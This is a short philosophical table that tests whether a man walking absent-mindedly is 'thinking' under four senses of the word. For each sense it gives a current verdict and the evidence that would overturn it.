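| What "thought" means | Present verdict | Finding that would change it |
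|---|---|---|
| A conscious episode | No | Evidence that walkers can become aware of the commands that set each step, for instance by reporting them correctly before the muscles respond. If people can have experiences that they are unable to report, no known experiment could rule out that he already experiences these commands. |
| The use of concepts in reasoning | No | Evidence that he can reason with the states that control his steps. He might, for example, use the height that his nervous system has set for his foot to judge whether a suitcase would clear the kerb, without seeing or feeling his leg move. |
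| Care and readiness to correct in acting | No | None, if he really isn't minding his steps. We could find that we had misdescribed him, for instance if he tests doubtful slabs and changes how he walks as a result. |
| Any information processing that guides flexible behaviour | Yes | None that is at all likely, because experiments have already shown that walkers adjust their steps to the ground. Someone could demand more flexibility than this, but that would change the definition. |
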